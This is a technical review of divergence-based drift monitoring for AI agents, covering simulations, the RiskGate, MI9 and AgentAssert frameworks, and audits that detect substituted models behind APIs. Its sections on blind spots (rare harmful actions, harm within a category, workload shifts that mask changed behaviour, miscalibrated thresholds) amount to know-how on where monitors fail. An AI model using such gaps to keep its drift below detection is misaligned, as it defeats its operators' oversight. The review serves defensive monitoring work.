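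The gap grew by design, because the components penalise uncertainty and the simulation increases that penalty over 400 steps. A second version held the gap at 5.2 points by restricting the most uncertainty-averse tenth of the components whenever the gap was too wide. The study acknowledges that this control has direct access to the true gap, which a real bank could only estimate. Because a single counterexample is enough, even a constructed one, the simulation still disproves the idea that a set of components must be fair overall if each passes its own check.

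### How early a divergence gives warning

The second simulation by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues tests whether a divergence can give earlier warning than counting prohibited actions. Each episode has 300 steps of 400 decisions, and each decision falls into one of eight categories, one of which is prohibited. The reference distribution assigns 1% of decisions to the prohibited category and stays fixed. Half of the 200 episodes contain drift, which starts between steps 60 and 139.

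One monitor follows the share of prohibited actions. The other computes

M₂ = 1 − JS(observed, expected) / ln 2,

which is 1 when the distributions match and 0 when they have no category in common. The researchers set both thresholds so that no more than 5% of the episodes without drift would raise a false alarm. A violation occurs when prohibited actions exceed 10% of decisions. The median warning came 65 steps before the violation for M₂ and 12 steps before it for the count.

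Most of that advantage arises because the simulation moves decisions only among the seven permitted categories for the first 70 steps of every drift. Prohibited actions begin to rise afterwards, so the count had nothing to detect during those steps. If the count's alarm usually came 12 steps before the violation, the violation must have come at least about 82 steps after the drift began, and M₂ must have taken at least 17 steps to react. The researchers describe the regime as deliberately constructed and don't claim that M₂ is generally better. Both monitors eventually distinguished drifting episodes from normal ones perfectly.

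The result could reverse if an agent's harmful actions shifted before its harmless ones. Suppose prohibited actions rise from 1% to 3% of 400 decisions and the permitted categories keep their proportions. At a false-alarm rate of no more than 5% per step, a count of prohibited actions would detect the rise in about 85% of steps, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence would detect it in about half. The divergence does worse because it combines differences across eight categories when only one of them matters. The comparison therefore depends on whether real agents shift their harmless actions first, which can't be established by a simulation that assumes they do.

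The 65-step lead also has no fixed length in time. At 400 decisions per step, it is 26,000 decisions, or 52 days at the invented bank's 500 calls a day. The bank would get 52 days' warning only if its agent's harmless behaviour drifted for that long before any prohibited behaviour increased.

In one of Marín and Chaudhary's worked examples, a credit agent handles 500 applications, 12% of them from a minority group. The share of minority applications it blocks rises steadily from 12% to 38%, while the share for everyone else stays at 12%. RiskGate intervenes at application 300, when the gap passes a preset target, whereas a standard significance test would have reacted at application 408. Marín and Chaudhary present this 108-application lead as the benefit of continuous monitoring.

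At application 300, however, the same test has a p-value of 0.152. If the agent treated both groups equally, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. RiskGate acts sooner because its target requires less evidence, which would also lead to more interventions when nothing is wrong. The example doesn't measure these unnecessary interventions because it includes no unchanged agent.

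The same example shows a weakness in combining several measures into one health score. At application 300, RiskGate extends the score's recent trend and predicts that it will reach zero 1,219 applications later. The fairness limit alone would be breached after only 181. The KL and stability measures hardly move, which keeps the average high. The forecast therefore overestimates the time left, which is the dangerous direction for a warning system, although Marín and Chaudhary call it conservative.

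### False alarms and the choice of comparison sample

A lead time is useful only alongside a false-alarm rate, which depends on how the monitor models unchanged behaviour. RiskGate generates 5,000 artificial windows from the baseline shares, computes the KL divergence of each, and sets the threshold at a value that few of them exceed. It allows each of its two channels a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, aiming for a combined chance of at most 1%.

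This procedure treats the baseline shares as exactly known. In the first worked example, they come from only 100 calls in three categories. With a full window of 200 calls, the baseline's sampling error triples the average divergence of an unchanged agent. A threshold meant to give false alarms in 0.5% of windows would then give them in about 17%. Resampling the baseline along with the window would correct the threshold.

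The threshold in the worked example doesn't quite follow the procedure either. Three categories and a window of 200 calls should give a limit of about 0.038 bits, but the example uses 0.085, which would give a false-alarm rate of about 2%. RiskGate can lower its thresholds automatically but needs a person to raise them, so an early run of false alarms could leave the monitor stricter until someone does.

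*From Admission to Invariants* examines whether to keep the baseline fixed or let it move with the agent. Its comparison monitor measures a rolling window against the agent's accumulated history. During the drift in tool shares, the monitor's value peaked at 0.388 at step 261 and fell to 0.270 by the end of the run, as drifted behaviour entered the history. A fixed baseline doesn't absorb drift, which is a strong argument for keeping the original even if the bank also uses a recent one.

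The simulation doesn't show which monitor is better overall. The comparison monitor had the higher value at the end of that run, 0.270 against 0.217, but the two numbers are on different scales. A fair test would have set both thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate on an agent that never changes. All the full runs in the paper contain drift, so that rate can't be measured from them. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues did set their thresholds this way.

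### Separate baselines for goals and customer groups

An agent's normal behaviour depends on its task. The bank's agent may mostly search and read when it answers a question, and mostly write when it corrects a record. Wang and colleagues therefore give MI9 a separate baseline for each goal. The monitor uses Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the frequencies of events, tools and sequences with the baseline for the current goal. For continuous quantities such as response times, it uses the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether values in one sample tend to be larger than those in the other and so doesn't require binning.

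In one illustration, a compliance agent keeps the goal of monitoring trading thresholds but begins to send fewer alerts. MI9 would flag this change in behaviour because the goal is the same. The design also partly separates changes in the agent's mix of tasks from changes in how it does them.

Comparing each goal separately leaves less data for each comparison. If the invented bank's 1,000 baseline calls and 500 window calls were spread evenly over ten goals, each comparison would use 100 baseline calls and 50 window calls, and the chance level would rise tenfold, from 0.006 to 0.06 nats. Wang and colleagues suggest borrowing baselines from similar goals while data are scarce, and starting with cautious thresholds. They give no window length or threshold, so nobody could reproduce the detector from their description alone.

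RiskGate's credit example shows how separate baselines can help. When the share of blocked applications in the minority group rises from 12% to 38%, the share over all applications rises only from 12% to about 15%. The KL divergence of outcomes is then about 0.004 nats for all applications and 0.22 nats for the minority group alone, about 50 times as much. The minority group supplies only 60 of the 500 applications, so its estimate is less precise, but the change is so much larger that a separate baseline is clearly worthwhile here.

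Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and compared it with two combinations of existing tools.

| Monitoring system | Violations detected | Reported false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MI9 | 99.81% | 0.0121 |
| OpenTelemetry with Open Policy Agent | 93.98% | 0.0242 |
| LangSmith with Open Policy Agent | 68.52% | 0.0000 |

These results are for the whole framework, which also includes permission checks and rules about the order of actions. Wang and colleagues don't report results with the drift detector switched off, so its contribution is unknown. The scenarios were also poorly suited to testing the detector. The largest groups were 362 scenarios without an attack, 149 with prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text that an agent reads), 148 with attempts to extract a model's training data and 111 with poisoned data. None of the listed types is gradual drift,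 and Wang and colleagues mention no earlier period in their description of the scenarios that could supply a baseline for each goal.

MI9 gave a warning at least one event before 67% of violations, compared with 34% for the OpenTelemetry combination and 11% for LangSmith. This is the closest thing to a result for the drift detector, but Wang and colleagues attribute the warnings both to drift detection and to the rules about order, which can recognise a forbidden sequence before it is complete.

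The false-positive rates are hard to interpret. They appear under a percentage heading, but the first could mean 0.0121% or 1.21%. Wang and colleagues also divide false alarms by all claimed detections, whereas the usual method is to divide them by the number of cases in which nothing was wrong. Their rate is lower when violations are common, and about two-thirds of the scenarios contain an attack.

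If 1.21% is the right reading and each attack counts as one violation, the figures imply about eight false alarms among the 362 harmless scenarios, or a false-alarm rate of 2.3% as usually defined. At that rate, a bank where one monitored window in 1,000 contained a violation would get about 23 false alarms for every real one.

The evaluation also relied heavily on Google's Gemini models. One version wrote the scenarios, another wrote the governance logs, and Gemini was also used to score the results against fixed rules. MI9's own logic is rule-based, but it is unclear from the description how much of the logs came from that logic and how much from a model's account of it. A model may well write violations that are easier to recognise than those of a working agent, so the 99.81% is best treated as a check that the framework's parts work together.

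### What a simulation can establish

The five studies differ most in where the actions came from and whether an unchanged agent served as a control.

| Study | Source of the actions | What the divergence compares | Unchanged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rath | simulated workflows; drift rule unpublished | KL: parameter values of each tool | none by design; stable group picked by the index |
| Marín and Chaudhary | assumed figures | KL: tools by customer tier | none |
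| Wang and colleagues | traces written by a language model | JS: events and tools for each goal | 362 scenarios without an attack |
| *From Admission to Invariants* | random draws with chosen probabilities | JS: shares of six tools | only the first 50 steps of each run |
| de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues | random draws with chosen probabilities | JS: shares of eight action types | half of the episodes |

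None of these simulations had a working language model choose actions over a long period. An operator can't learn from them how often agents drift, how quickly, or whether harmless changes come first. The fall in task success that Rath reports comes closest to such a finding, but it rests on an index that partly measures failure and gives KL divergence a weight of one-twelfth.

Simulations are well suited to disproving general claims. One constructed case can show that permitted actions can add up to a very different pattern, or that a pooled divergence can stay near zero while one group of customers fares much worse. Simulations can also measure false alarms exactly if the simulated log resembles the real one. A log of independent random draws does not, because real calls come in sessions.

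An operator can narrow that gap by planting known changes in real logs. The bank could take recorded sessions from a normal month, add deletions to a chosen share of them, and measure how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm. The untouched sessions, which keep the real links between calls, would give the false-alarm rate. The bank would still have to choose which changes to plant, and should include some in which the harmful action's frequency changes first.

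## What has been measured on real models and deployed systems

Companies that rent out language models can change them without telling customers, and researchers have measured how reliably a customer could notice. Unlike the simulations, these audits use the outputs of working models. They compare text instead of tool calls, but an agent's operator also has to judge from outputs alone whether the system has changed.

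### Detecting a changed model from its text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked whether companies that sell API access to Meta's Llama models were serving the models that Meta had released. The auditor collects several completions of each prompt from both the API and a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two samples come from the same distribution. To monitor drift, the auditor can instead take the trusted sample from the same API at an earlier date.

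KL divergence works poorly when each distinct completion is treated as its own category. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so two 50-token completions are seldom identical. The baseline sample and a later sample might therefore have no completions in common, even if the model had not changed. KL divergence without smoothing would then be infinite, and JS divergence would be at its maximum.

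Gao and colleagues use a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead, because it lets the auditor choose which features of the text to compare. Their version measures the similarity of two completions of the same prompt by the number of positions at which they have the same token. The statistic is then

MMD = (average similarity within sample A) + (average similarity within sample B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

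The statistic is positive when completions from different sources are less similar than completions from the same source. To see how large a value chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle completions between the two samples many times and recompute the statistic each time.

This is still a comparison of frequencies. For a single position, the formula reduces to the sum of squared differences between the two sets of token shares. Applied to the invented bank's tool shares, it gives 0.0142, as in the earlier example of merging categories. For longer texts, the statistic adds up these sums over all positions, apart from a scaling factor, so it ignores how tokens combine. It could not distinguish a model that opens half its replies with "Dear customer" and half with "Good morning" from one that opens half with "Dear morning" and half with "Good customer".

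Ignoring combinations makes the test much more sensitive in small samples. In simulations with 25 prompts, 50-token completions and a 5% significance level, it needed fewer samples than a chi-squared test, a test that adds up absolute differences in counts, and a test that looks for exact matches. With an average of ten completions per prompt, its median power was 77.4% against altered versions of five models. Some versions were quantised (their weights were stored less precisely to save memory) and others were watermarked. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest quantisation, to 16 bits.

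The test was better at detecting the replacement of one model by another. In a character-by-character comparison of 13 models, it detected every swap in every run, except between some pairs of Llama models, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time. A provider that wants to cut costs without customers noticing would probably be most tempted to substitute a closely related model.

The researchers then audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, each consisting of one model from one provider, across nine providers and four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its text differed from that of both the full-precision and 16-bit versions of the model at the 1% significance level. Eleven endpoints failed, whereas chance would produce about 0.3 failures if all 31 were faithful. The most expensive audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited providers,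 whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and states that he did not share the work with any audited provider before its release.

A failed audit does not reveal whether the provider quantised the model, set a decoding parameter incorrectly or served different weights. A large statistic also does not necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming tasks, MMD explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. Some pairs had a large MMD and nearly equal accuracy because both models usually failed, but in different ways. A divergence used to monitor an agent is likely to have the same limitation, since it measures how different the outputs are and not how good they are.

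*Model Equality Testing* has since become a standard point of comparison. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known commercial models. The models that one service sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 produced outputs that differed from those of the official models at the 5% significance level, on both a mathematics and a science benchmark. According to the study, passing the test does not prove that a service is faithful, because the result covers only the samples tested.

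### Partial substitution and honest variation

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by replacing the model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) evaluates detection methods against this attack, called randomised substitution, and others. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) designs a test for it. The auditor ranks each API response among a local copy's responses to the same prompt. If the API is serving the same model, every rank is equally likely.

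Honest providers also choose different temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token), penalise repetition to different degrees, and may add their own instructions to each prompt. An audit calibrated against one reference setup can mistake any of these choices for a different model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two causes. Its reasoning is that a provider's settings shift all responses somewhat, while partial substitution produces a few responses that are very unusual for the claimed model. The test has four steps:

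1. Use a local copy of the claimed model to compute how surprising each returned token is, and subtract the surprise the model would expect on average at that point. Add up the differences over the response and divide by their expected standard deviation to get a score.
2. Choose the single temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch as close as possible to an average of zero, which absorbs most of the effect of the provider's settings.
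3. Count the responses that still score above 3.
4. Compare the count with a limit set by running the same procedure on the local model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The limit is the highest of the configurations' 95th percentiles.

For example, suppose the claimed model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10% at each of 30 positions. Its responses would contain about three of the rarer tokens on average. A response with seven of them scores 2.4, and one with eight scores 3.0, which is just high enough to count as unusual.

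The score differs from KL divergence. If P is the actual source of the text and Q is the claimed model, the average excess surprise per token is D(P‖Q) plus the entropy of P minus the entropy of Q. The auditor cannot separate these terms because the API does not return P's probabilities. A substitute that writes more predictably than the claimed model can therefore have a low score despite a large KL divergence. If Q gave two tokens equal probabilities and P produced one of them 90% of the time, the average excess surprise would be zero, while D(P‖Q) would be 0.368 nats.

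The evaluation used 143,955 responses and 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest, of which 17 served a Qwen model and nine served a Gemma model. The table shows results for audits of 200 requests in which a cheaper or older related model answered a random 10%, or about 20.

| Claimed model | Maximum response length | Substitution detected | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint |
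|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 tokens | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 400 tokens | 69% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 30 tokens | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 400 tokens | 100% | 6.9% |

The median detection rate across all 16 combinations of substitute and setting was 99%. This is a strong result for such a small share of altered responses, but a customer who audited the worst endpoint daily would still get about two false alarms a month.

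The false-alarm rates were measured on responses from real endpoints, but the detection rates were measured on constructed mixtures, in which a substitute's real API responses replaced some of the text from a local copy of the claimed model. The researchers had to judge which endpoints were honest from documentation and a short probe, so if one of them was secretly substituting models, a correct detection would count as a false alarm. They analysed another ten endpoints separately because these used very low precision, added their own instructions or ignored the requested temperature, so the false-alarm rates in the table do not cover such services.

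Detection depended on how the host ran the substitute model as well as on which model it was. With responses of up to 400 tokens, the test detected the previous Qwen release in 69% of audits when an outside provider hosted it, but in none when the developer's own platform did. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the detection rate to 93% for the outside provider and left it at zero for the developer's platform.

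The older tests did worse. Adapted versions of *Model Equality Testing* and the rank-based test, calibrated on the same legitimate configurations, both failed to detect a 10% substitution in any of the short-response audits. A separate check with ten responses per prompt, closer to the original design of *Model Equality Testing*, also detected nothing, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. These results are compatible with the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported, because in their simulations every response came from the altered model and the calibration had to allow for fewer legitimate configurations. Averaging over the whole batch makes it hard to distinguish a large change in 20 responses from a small change in all 200.

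An operator who accepts several configurations of an agent as normal faces the same trade-off. Suppose the bank approves two versions of its prompt, and the second makes the agent's tool use diverge from the baseline by 0.03 nats. With 1,000 baseline calls and 500 calls in the window, the 5% limit is 0.014 nats if only the first version counts as normal. Allowing for the second would raise the limit to about 0.06 nats, and the bank's observed divergence of 0.0376 nats would no longer cause an alarm. The bank can avoid this by keeping a separate baseline for each version, provided the log records which version was running.

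In the audits, the auditor chooses the prompts, so a difference in the text cannot come from a different mix of customers. In *API-TAIL*, the auditor also has the claimed model's weights and can compute exactly how improbable each response is under that model, although this means the test cannot be used on models whose weights are unreleased. An agent's operator usually has no access to the weights and cannot choose the prompts, so they must measure whatever work arrives. A bank could control the prompts by giving its agent the same test jobs every night and comparing only those runs.

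### How much tool use varies between identical runs

Repeated test jobs are informative only if the operator knows how much an unchanged agent varies. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task. They used all 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, a customer service simulation, that earlier researchers had verified as error-free. The τ-bench tasks involve actions such as issuing refunds and changing bookings, much like the work of the invented bank's agent.

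Five runs of one task form ten pairs. For each pair, the researchers computed the JS divergence between the frequencies of the action types. They also computed the edit distance between the two action sequences (the smallest number of insertions, removals and replacements that turns one into the other) and divided it by the length of the longer sequence. They then averaged each measure over the pairs and subtracted each average from 1 to get two consistency scores.

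The frequency score was much higher than the order score. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents reliably choose similar types of action but vary in when they take them. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, lists the two scores separately for each agent.

This conclusion is plausible, but part of the gap comes from the formulas. For small changes, JS divergence grows with the square of the change, while edit distance grows in proportion to the number of edits. For example, in an invented job at the bank, the original run consists of search, read, write, delete and send. The table compares this run with three possible repeats. It also includes two simpler scores proposed in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), which uses consistency between runs to estimate an agent's uncertainty. One checks whether the first action matches. The other divides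 the number of action types that occur in both runs by the number that occur in either.

| Repeat run | Same first action | Same set of actions | Frequencies (1 − JS in bits) | Order (1 − edit distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes before writing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Makes one extra search | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Leaves out the deletion | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The order score is the lower of the last two scores in every row. In the second row, the agent only repeated a search at the start, but the order score fell by 0.17 and the frequency score by 0.02. A better check would shuffle the actions within each run and measure how much the order score fell. If shuffling made little difference, the agents' order of work would be close to random.

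The first row matters most to the bank because an agent that deletes an old address before saving the new one could lose both if the write fails. The frequency score does not detect this ordering. The results also suggest that a divergence based on transitions between actions would vary more between normal periods, so it would need more data or a higher threshold.

Rabanser and colleagues probably underestimate the variation in ordinary use, because they set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, which removes most of the randomness in choosing tokens. They note that this may overestimate reliability. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to solve a task. A bank that upgrades its model may therefore need a new threshold as well as a new baseline.

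*AgentMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking agents' behaviour, shows how small differences build up during a task. It compares the distributions over possible actions elicited from the same model in three independent runs. The comparison shows how far an unchanged model can vary, though the distributions are not counts from a log.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks compared | JS divergence at the first step | JS divergence overall |
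|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, DeepSeek-Chat | 542 task pairs | 0.070 | 0.176 |
| ALFWorld, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 140 trajectories | 0.077 | 0.460 |

The runs begin in the same situation, so their first steps are similar. One different choice then changes the situation, which leads to different later choices. Over the whole task, the average divergence between ALFWorld runs was 46% of the maximum if the values are in bits, or 66% if in nats. The paper attributes the lower value for ToolBench to its more restricted choice of actions, although the two benchmarks also used different models.

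Such values would set off most of the alarms proposed for agents, even though the model had not changed. But they apply to single tasks, while a log window contains many, and pooling the tasks cancels out much of the variation. A threshold designed for a whole day's calls is therefore unsuitable for one customer's job.

Besides how much normal runs vary, an operator needs to know whether the divergence rises when something goes wrong. Rabanser and colleagues made API and tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. They compared the agents' accuracy with and without these faults, but not their action frequencies. Running the same comparison on action counts would show whether a frequency divergence detects such faults, and how it compares with a measure that includes the order of actions.

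The API audits report error rates for statistics computed on text, and the repeated-run studies measure how much agents vary. None of these studies reports a false-alarm or detection rate for KL divergence on a deployed agent's log, so an operator who needs those rates has to measure them on the agent's own log.

### AgentAssert and the 0.877 threshold

AgentAssert, a software library that checks an agent's actions against a written contract, includes a frequency divergence among its measures. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) divides the rules in such a contract into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break if it recovers within a set number of steps. The bank might make "never reveal another customer's data" a hard rule and "keep a professional tone" a soft one.

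The library's drift score is

drift = w₁ × (weighted share of rules broken) + w₂ × JS(recent actions, reference actions),

where the two weights add up to 1 and the JS divergence is in bits. Bhardwaj calls the first part a lagging indicator, because it rises only after the agent has broken a rule, and the second part a leading one. As in the simulations, this assumes that an agent's harmless actions shift before it breaks a rule.

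One of Bhardwaj's two tests of the AgentAssert library was a benchmark of 200 invented scenarios, each with a written record of five to eight steps and a list of the violations it contained. No language model chose the actions. AgentAssert found every listed violation. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this confirms the software follows its specification but does not measure detection on live agents. The records are also too short to give a useful divergence. With five tools and eight calls, sampling noise alone would produce a JS divergence of roughly 0.09 bits.

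The other test covered 1,980 sessions with seven models from six vendors. Agents with a contract complied with 88–100% of the hard rules. The library detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that went unnoticed in sessions without a contract. That difference largely follows from the design, because a system cannot detect violations of rules it does not check. The headline results do not separate the contribution of the JS divergence from that of the rules.

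Bhardwaj also reports that contracts kept drift below 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The supporting theorem assumes that drift grows at a steady rate α and that the contract reduces it at a rate of γ times its current size. The two effects balance at α/γ, so with α = 0.02 and γ = 0.10 the drift would average 0.20. Drift stays bounded because the model assumes that the correction strengthens as drift increases. The paper's condition that γ be greater than α guarantees only that average drift is below 1, the maximum possible score.

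The sequel, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), distinguishes enforcing a contract, which restricts what the agent can do, from certifying it, which establishes an upper limit on how often the restricted agent breaks the contract. The agent can still drift from the soft rules even when the hard rules are perfectly enforced.

The symbol Θ in Bhardwaj's first paper stands for a reliability index, which combines four quantities:

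Θ = a₁ × (average compliance) + a₂ × (1 − average drift) + a₃ × 1/(1 + recovery effort) + a₄ × (compliance under stress ÷ normal compliance).

The weights add up to 1, and a higher value is better. Bhardwaj's later paper, *Qualixar OS*, instead uses Θ for the JS divergence above which the system suspends an automated judge. It sets Θ = 0.877 and attributes the value to AgentAssert, which it says calibrated the threshold over 18,000 agent sessions. The AgentAssert paper reports only 1,980 sessions in its evaluation.

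A value of 0.877 makes more sense as a minimum for the reliability index, since the average index in each of the seven parts of AgentAssert's benchmark was higher, from 0.887 to 0.985. *Qualixar OS* may therefore present a reliability score as a limit on divergence, although the two papers neither confirm nor rule this out. Such a mistake would reverse the number's meaning, because 0.877 is a fairly good reliability score but an extremely large divergence.

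AgentAssert measures JS divergence in bits, and in that unit the divergence can never be larger than the share of events that have moved to a different category. At least 87.7% of a judge's scores would therefore have to move before the system suspended the judge. In nats, the divergence could never reach the threshold.

The limit would be just as ineffective for tool calls. If the bank's agent began to make 95% of its calls to an export tool it had never used, and the remaining 5% kept their old proportions, the JS divergence would be 0.855 bits, still below the limit. An operator should set a limit from the variation in the agent's own normal sessions rather than adopt 0.877 in either unit.

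### What operators are advised to do

*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services, recommends measuring an agent's normal behaviour for two to four weeks. It suggests tracking measures such as how often the agent chooses each tool, how many reasoning steps it takes, how often it passes a case to a person, and how many tasks it completes. The page gives no detection or false-alarm rates and does not compare operators who follow the advice with those who don't, so it does not show whether the advice works.

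The recommended period is reasonable for the invented bank. At 500 calls a day, the baseline would contain 7,000 calls after two weeks and 14,000 after four. To detect a doubling of deletions from 1% to 2% of calls with 90% power, the bank would need a window of about 1,660 calls with the shorter baseline and 1,480 with the longer one. The extra two weeks would therefore speed up detection by less than half a day. They mainly help to cover the working cycle, because a two-week baseline can easily miss the end of the month.

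AWS recommends its own anomaly-detection service, which learns a normal range for each metric and updates it automatically. The bank could use both methods, setting a range for each of the few actions that matter most, such as deletions, and using the divergence for changes that nobody anticipated.

The guidance also recommends an automated investigation for slow responses or errors, human review for unusual behaviour, and immediate escalation for anything relevant to security. A rise in the bank's overall divergence would go to a reviewer, while an export of customer data by an agent that had never exported anything would go straight to the security team. AWS suggests showing anomalies alongside software releases and configuration changes, which would help the reviewer find a likely cause.

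AWS advises operators to update the baseline on a rolling basis, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. It reasons that normal behaviour changes as an agent matures, so every day would eventually look unusual against a baseline fixed at deployment. The bank should also keep its original baseline, because gradual drift can become part of a rolling one.

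## When the number misleads as a measure of abnormal operation

RiskGate blocks an agent's actions when the divergence passes a threshold, on the reasoning that a high divergence suggests abnormal operation and abnormal operation suggests danger. Both steps can fail. The divergence can rise while the agent behaves exactly as before, and it can stay near zero while the agent does more harm. Most of these failures have remedies, which usually require data or a reviewer's time.

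### Workload shift

Suppose the invented bank's agent handles two kinds of task, refunds and enquiries. It writes to a record in 50% of refund tasks and 5% of enquiries. Refunds make up 20% of tasks in the baseline, but then a billing error raises their share to 50%. The agent still handles each kind of task the same way, but the share of tasks with a write rises from 14% to 27.5%. If the bank counts only whether a task included a write, the divergence is 0.062 nats.

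A significance test would not help here. With 1,000 tasks in the baseline and 500 in the window, the test statistic is 41, far above the 6.6 needed for significance at the 1% level. The test correctly shows that the frequencies have changed, but not whether the agent or its customers caused the change.

To separate the two, the bank can record the task type with each outcome.

| Task and outcome | Q | P | P ln(P/Q) |
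|---|---|---|---|
| refund with a write | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.229 |
| refund without a write | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.229 |
| enquiry with a write | 0.040 | 0.025 | −0.012 |
| enquiry without a write | 0.760 | 0.475 | −0.223 |
| **Total** | 1 | 1 | **0.223** |

The chain rule for KL divergence splits this total into a task part and a behaviour part:

D(task and action) = D(task) + Σ P(task) × D(action within that task).

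The task part compares the 50/50 mix with the 20/80 mix and comes to 0.223 nats. The behaviour part is zero, because the agent writes as often in refunds, and as often in enquiries, as it did before. The whole divergence therefore comes from the workload. (The total is larger than 0.062 because the write count merges the two kinds of task.)

A workload shift can also hide a change in behaviour. Suppose refunds rise to 50% of tasks and the agent now makes a write in only 23% of refunds, perhaps because it tells customers that a refund is on its way without recording it. The overall share of tasks with a write is then 14%, the same as in the baseline, and the divergence of the write count is zero. The behaviour part given by the chain rule is still 0.077 nats.

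Splitting the data raises the chance level, as it does with MI9's separate baselines for each goal. With the same 1,000 baseline tasks and 500 new ones, the chance level is 0.0036 nats for the behaviour part, compared with 0.0015 for the pooled write count. The problem is worst for the kind of task that has grown the most, because the baseline contains few examples of it. If refunds had made up only 1% of baseline tasks, the bank would have ten old refunds to compare with 250 new ones, and the chance level for refunds alone would be about 0.05 nats.

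A compromise is to reweight the baseline to the current mix of tasks. The bank applies the old write rates to a workload that is half refunds, which gives expected writes in 27.5% of tasks, and compares the current overall write rate with that figure. In the first scenario the divergence is zero, as it should be. In the second, where the agent neglects refunds, it is 0.052 nats. This is less than the 0.077 from the separate comparisons, because pooling loses information.

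Comparing each group of agents separately can also miss a small change that occurs in all of them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a support operation in which each group has its own monitoring system. In the first week, the technical specialists pass one percentage point more cases to senior staff. That is 1.3 standard deviations, below the alarm threshold of 2, so their monitor reports normal operation. If three groups of equal size each moved by 1.3 standard deviations in the same direction, the combined shift would be 1.3 × √3, or 2.25 standard deviations, and a monitor that combined the groups would raise an alarm. Monitoring therefore needs a combined test as well as the separate ones.

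The split is only as accurate as the task labels. If the bank labels a task as a refund whenever the agent issues one, an agent that starts refunding customers who only asked a question will appear to have received more refund requests. The label should come from the customer's first message, before the agent has acted. Even then, the agent can influence which tasks it receives. If it handles refunds badly, the same customers will contact it again, and their complaints will count towards the task part.

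### Rare harm and harm within a category

Suppose deletions rise from 1% to 1.2% of the bank's calls and searches fall from 50% to 49.8%. The divergence is 0.0002 nats, about one-thirtieth of the chance level for a 500-call window. At 500 calls a day, the agent now deletes six records a day instead of five. If the extra daily deletion is a mistake, the bank loses about 365 records a year to it.

A larger sample would reveal the rise, but collecting it would take months. The G-test on all five tools would need about 80,000 calls in each period to detect the rise with 90% power, which is 160 days of records for the baseline and another 160 for the window. A test on deletions alone would still need about 55,000 calls in each period.

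If a harmful deletion replaces a harmless one, the divergence doesn't change, however long the bank waits, because both actions have the label "delete". Better labels would help only a little. Suppose the labels distinguished mistaken deletions from correct ones, and mistaken ones rose from 1% to 50% of all deletions. By the chain rule, the change within the category is 1.61 nats, but deletions make up only 1% of calls, so it adds 0.016 nats to the total. With six categories and a window of 500 calls, the 5% limit is 0.017 nats, so the score would typically be no higher than the limit even if half of the agent's deletions were wrong.

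### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality, which gave the earlier limit of 22% on the events that can have moved at 0.1 nats, is usually written with the total variation distance (TV). This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, or the smallest fraction of events that would have to change category. With D in nats,

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( D(P‖Q) / 2 ).

*KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) gives a short proof that the divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. The proof starts with two categories and a fixed baseline share. As a function of the window's share, u, the divergence has second derivative 1/(u(1 − u)), which is never less than 4, so the divergence is at least twice the squared difference between the window's share and the baseline share. With more categories, the proof merges those whose share grew into one group and the rest into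 another. Each group's share then differs between the window and the baseline by the total variation distance, and merging never raises the divergence, so the inequality still holds.

The bank's original window has a divergence of 0.0376 nats, so by the inequality at most 13.7% of calls can have moved. The true figure is 10%, so the bound is fairly close.

Pinsker's inequality is of little use for deletions. It limits the change in every action's share of calls to the same number of percentage points, so it guarantees only that deletions make up no more than 14.7% of calls, compared with 1% in the baseline. To guarantee that deletions had at most doubled, the bank would need a divergence below 0.0002 nats, which a 500-call window almost never produces even when the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

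Solving the two-category divergence for the largest possible share gives a tighter limit. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that this has to be done numerically and that the result is much tighter than simpler bounds when probabilities are small. At a divergence of 0.0376, the exact limit on the share of deletions is 4.8% instead of 14.7%, but deletions could still become almost five times as common as in the baseline.

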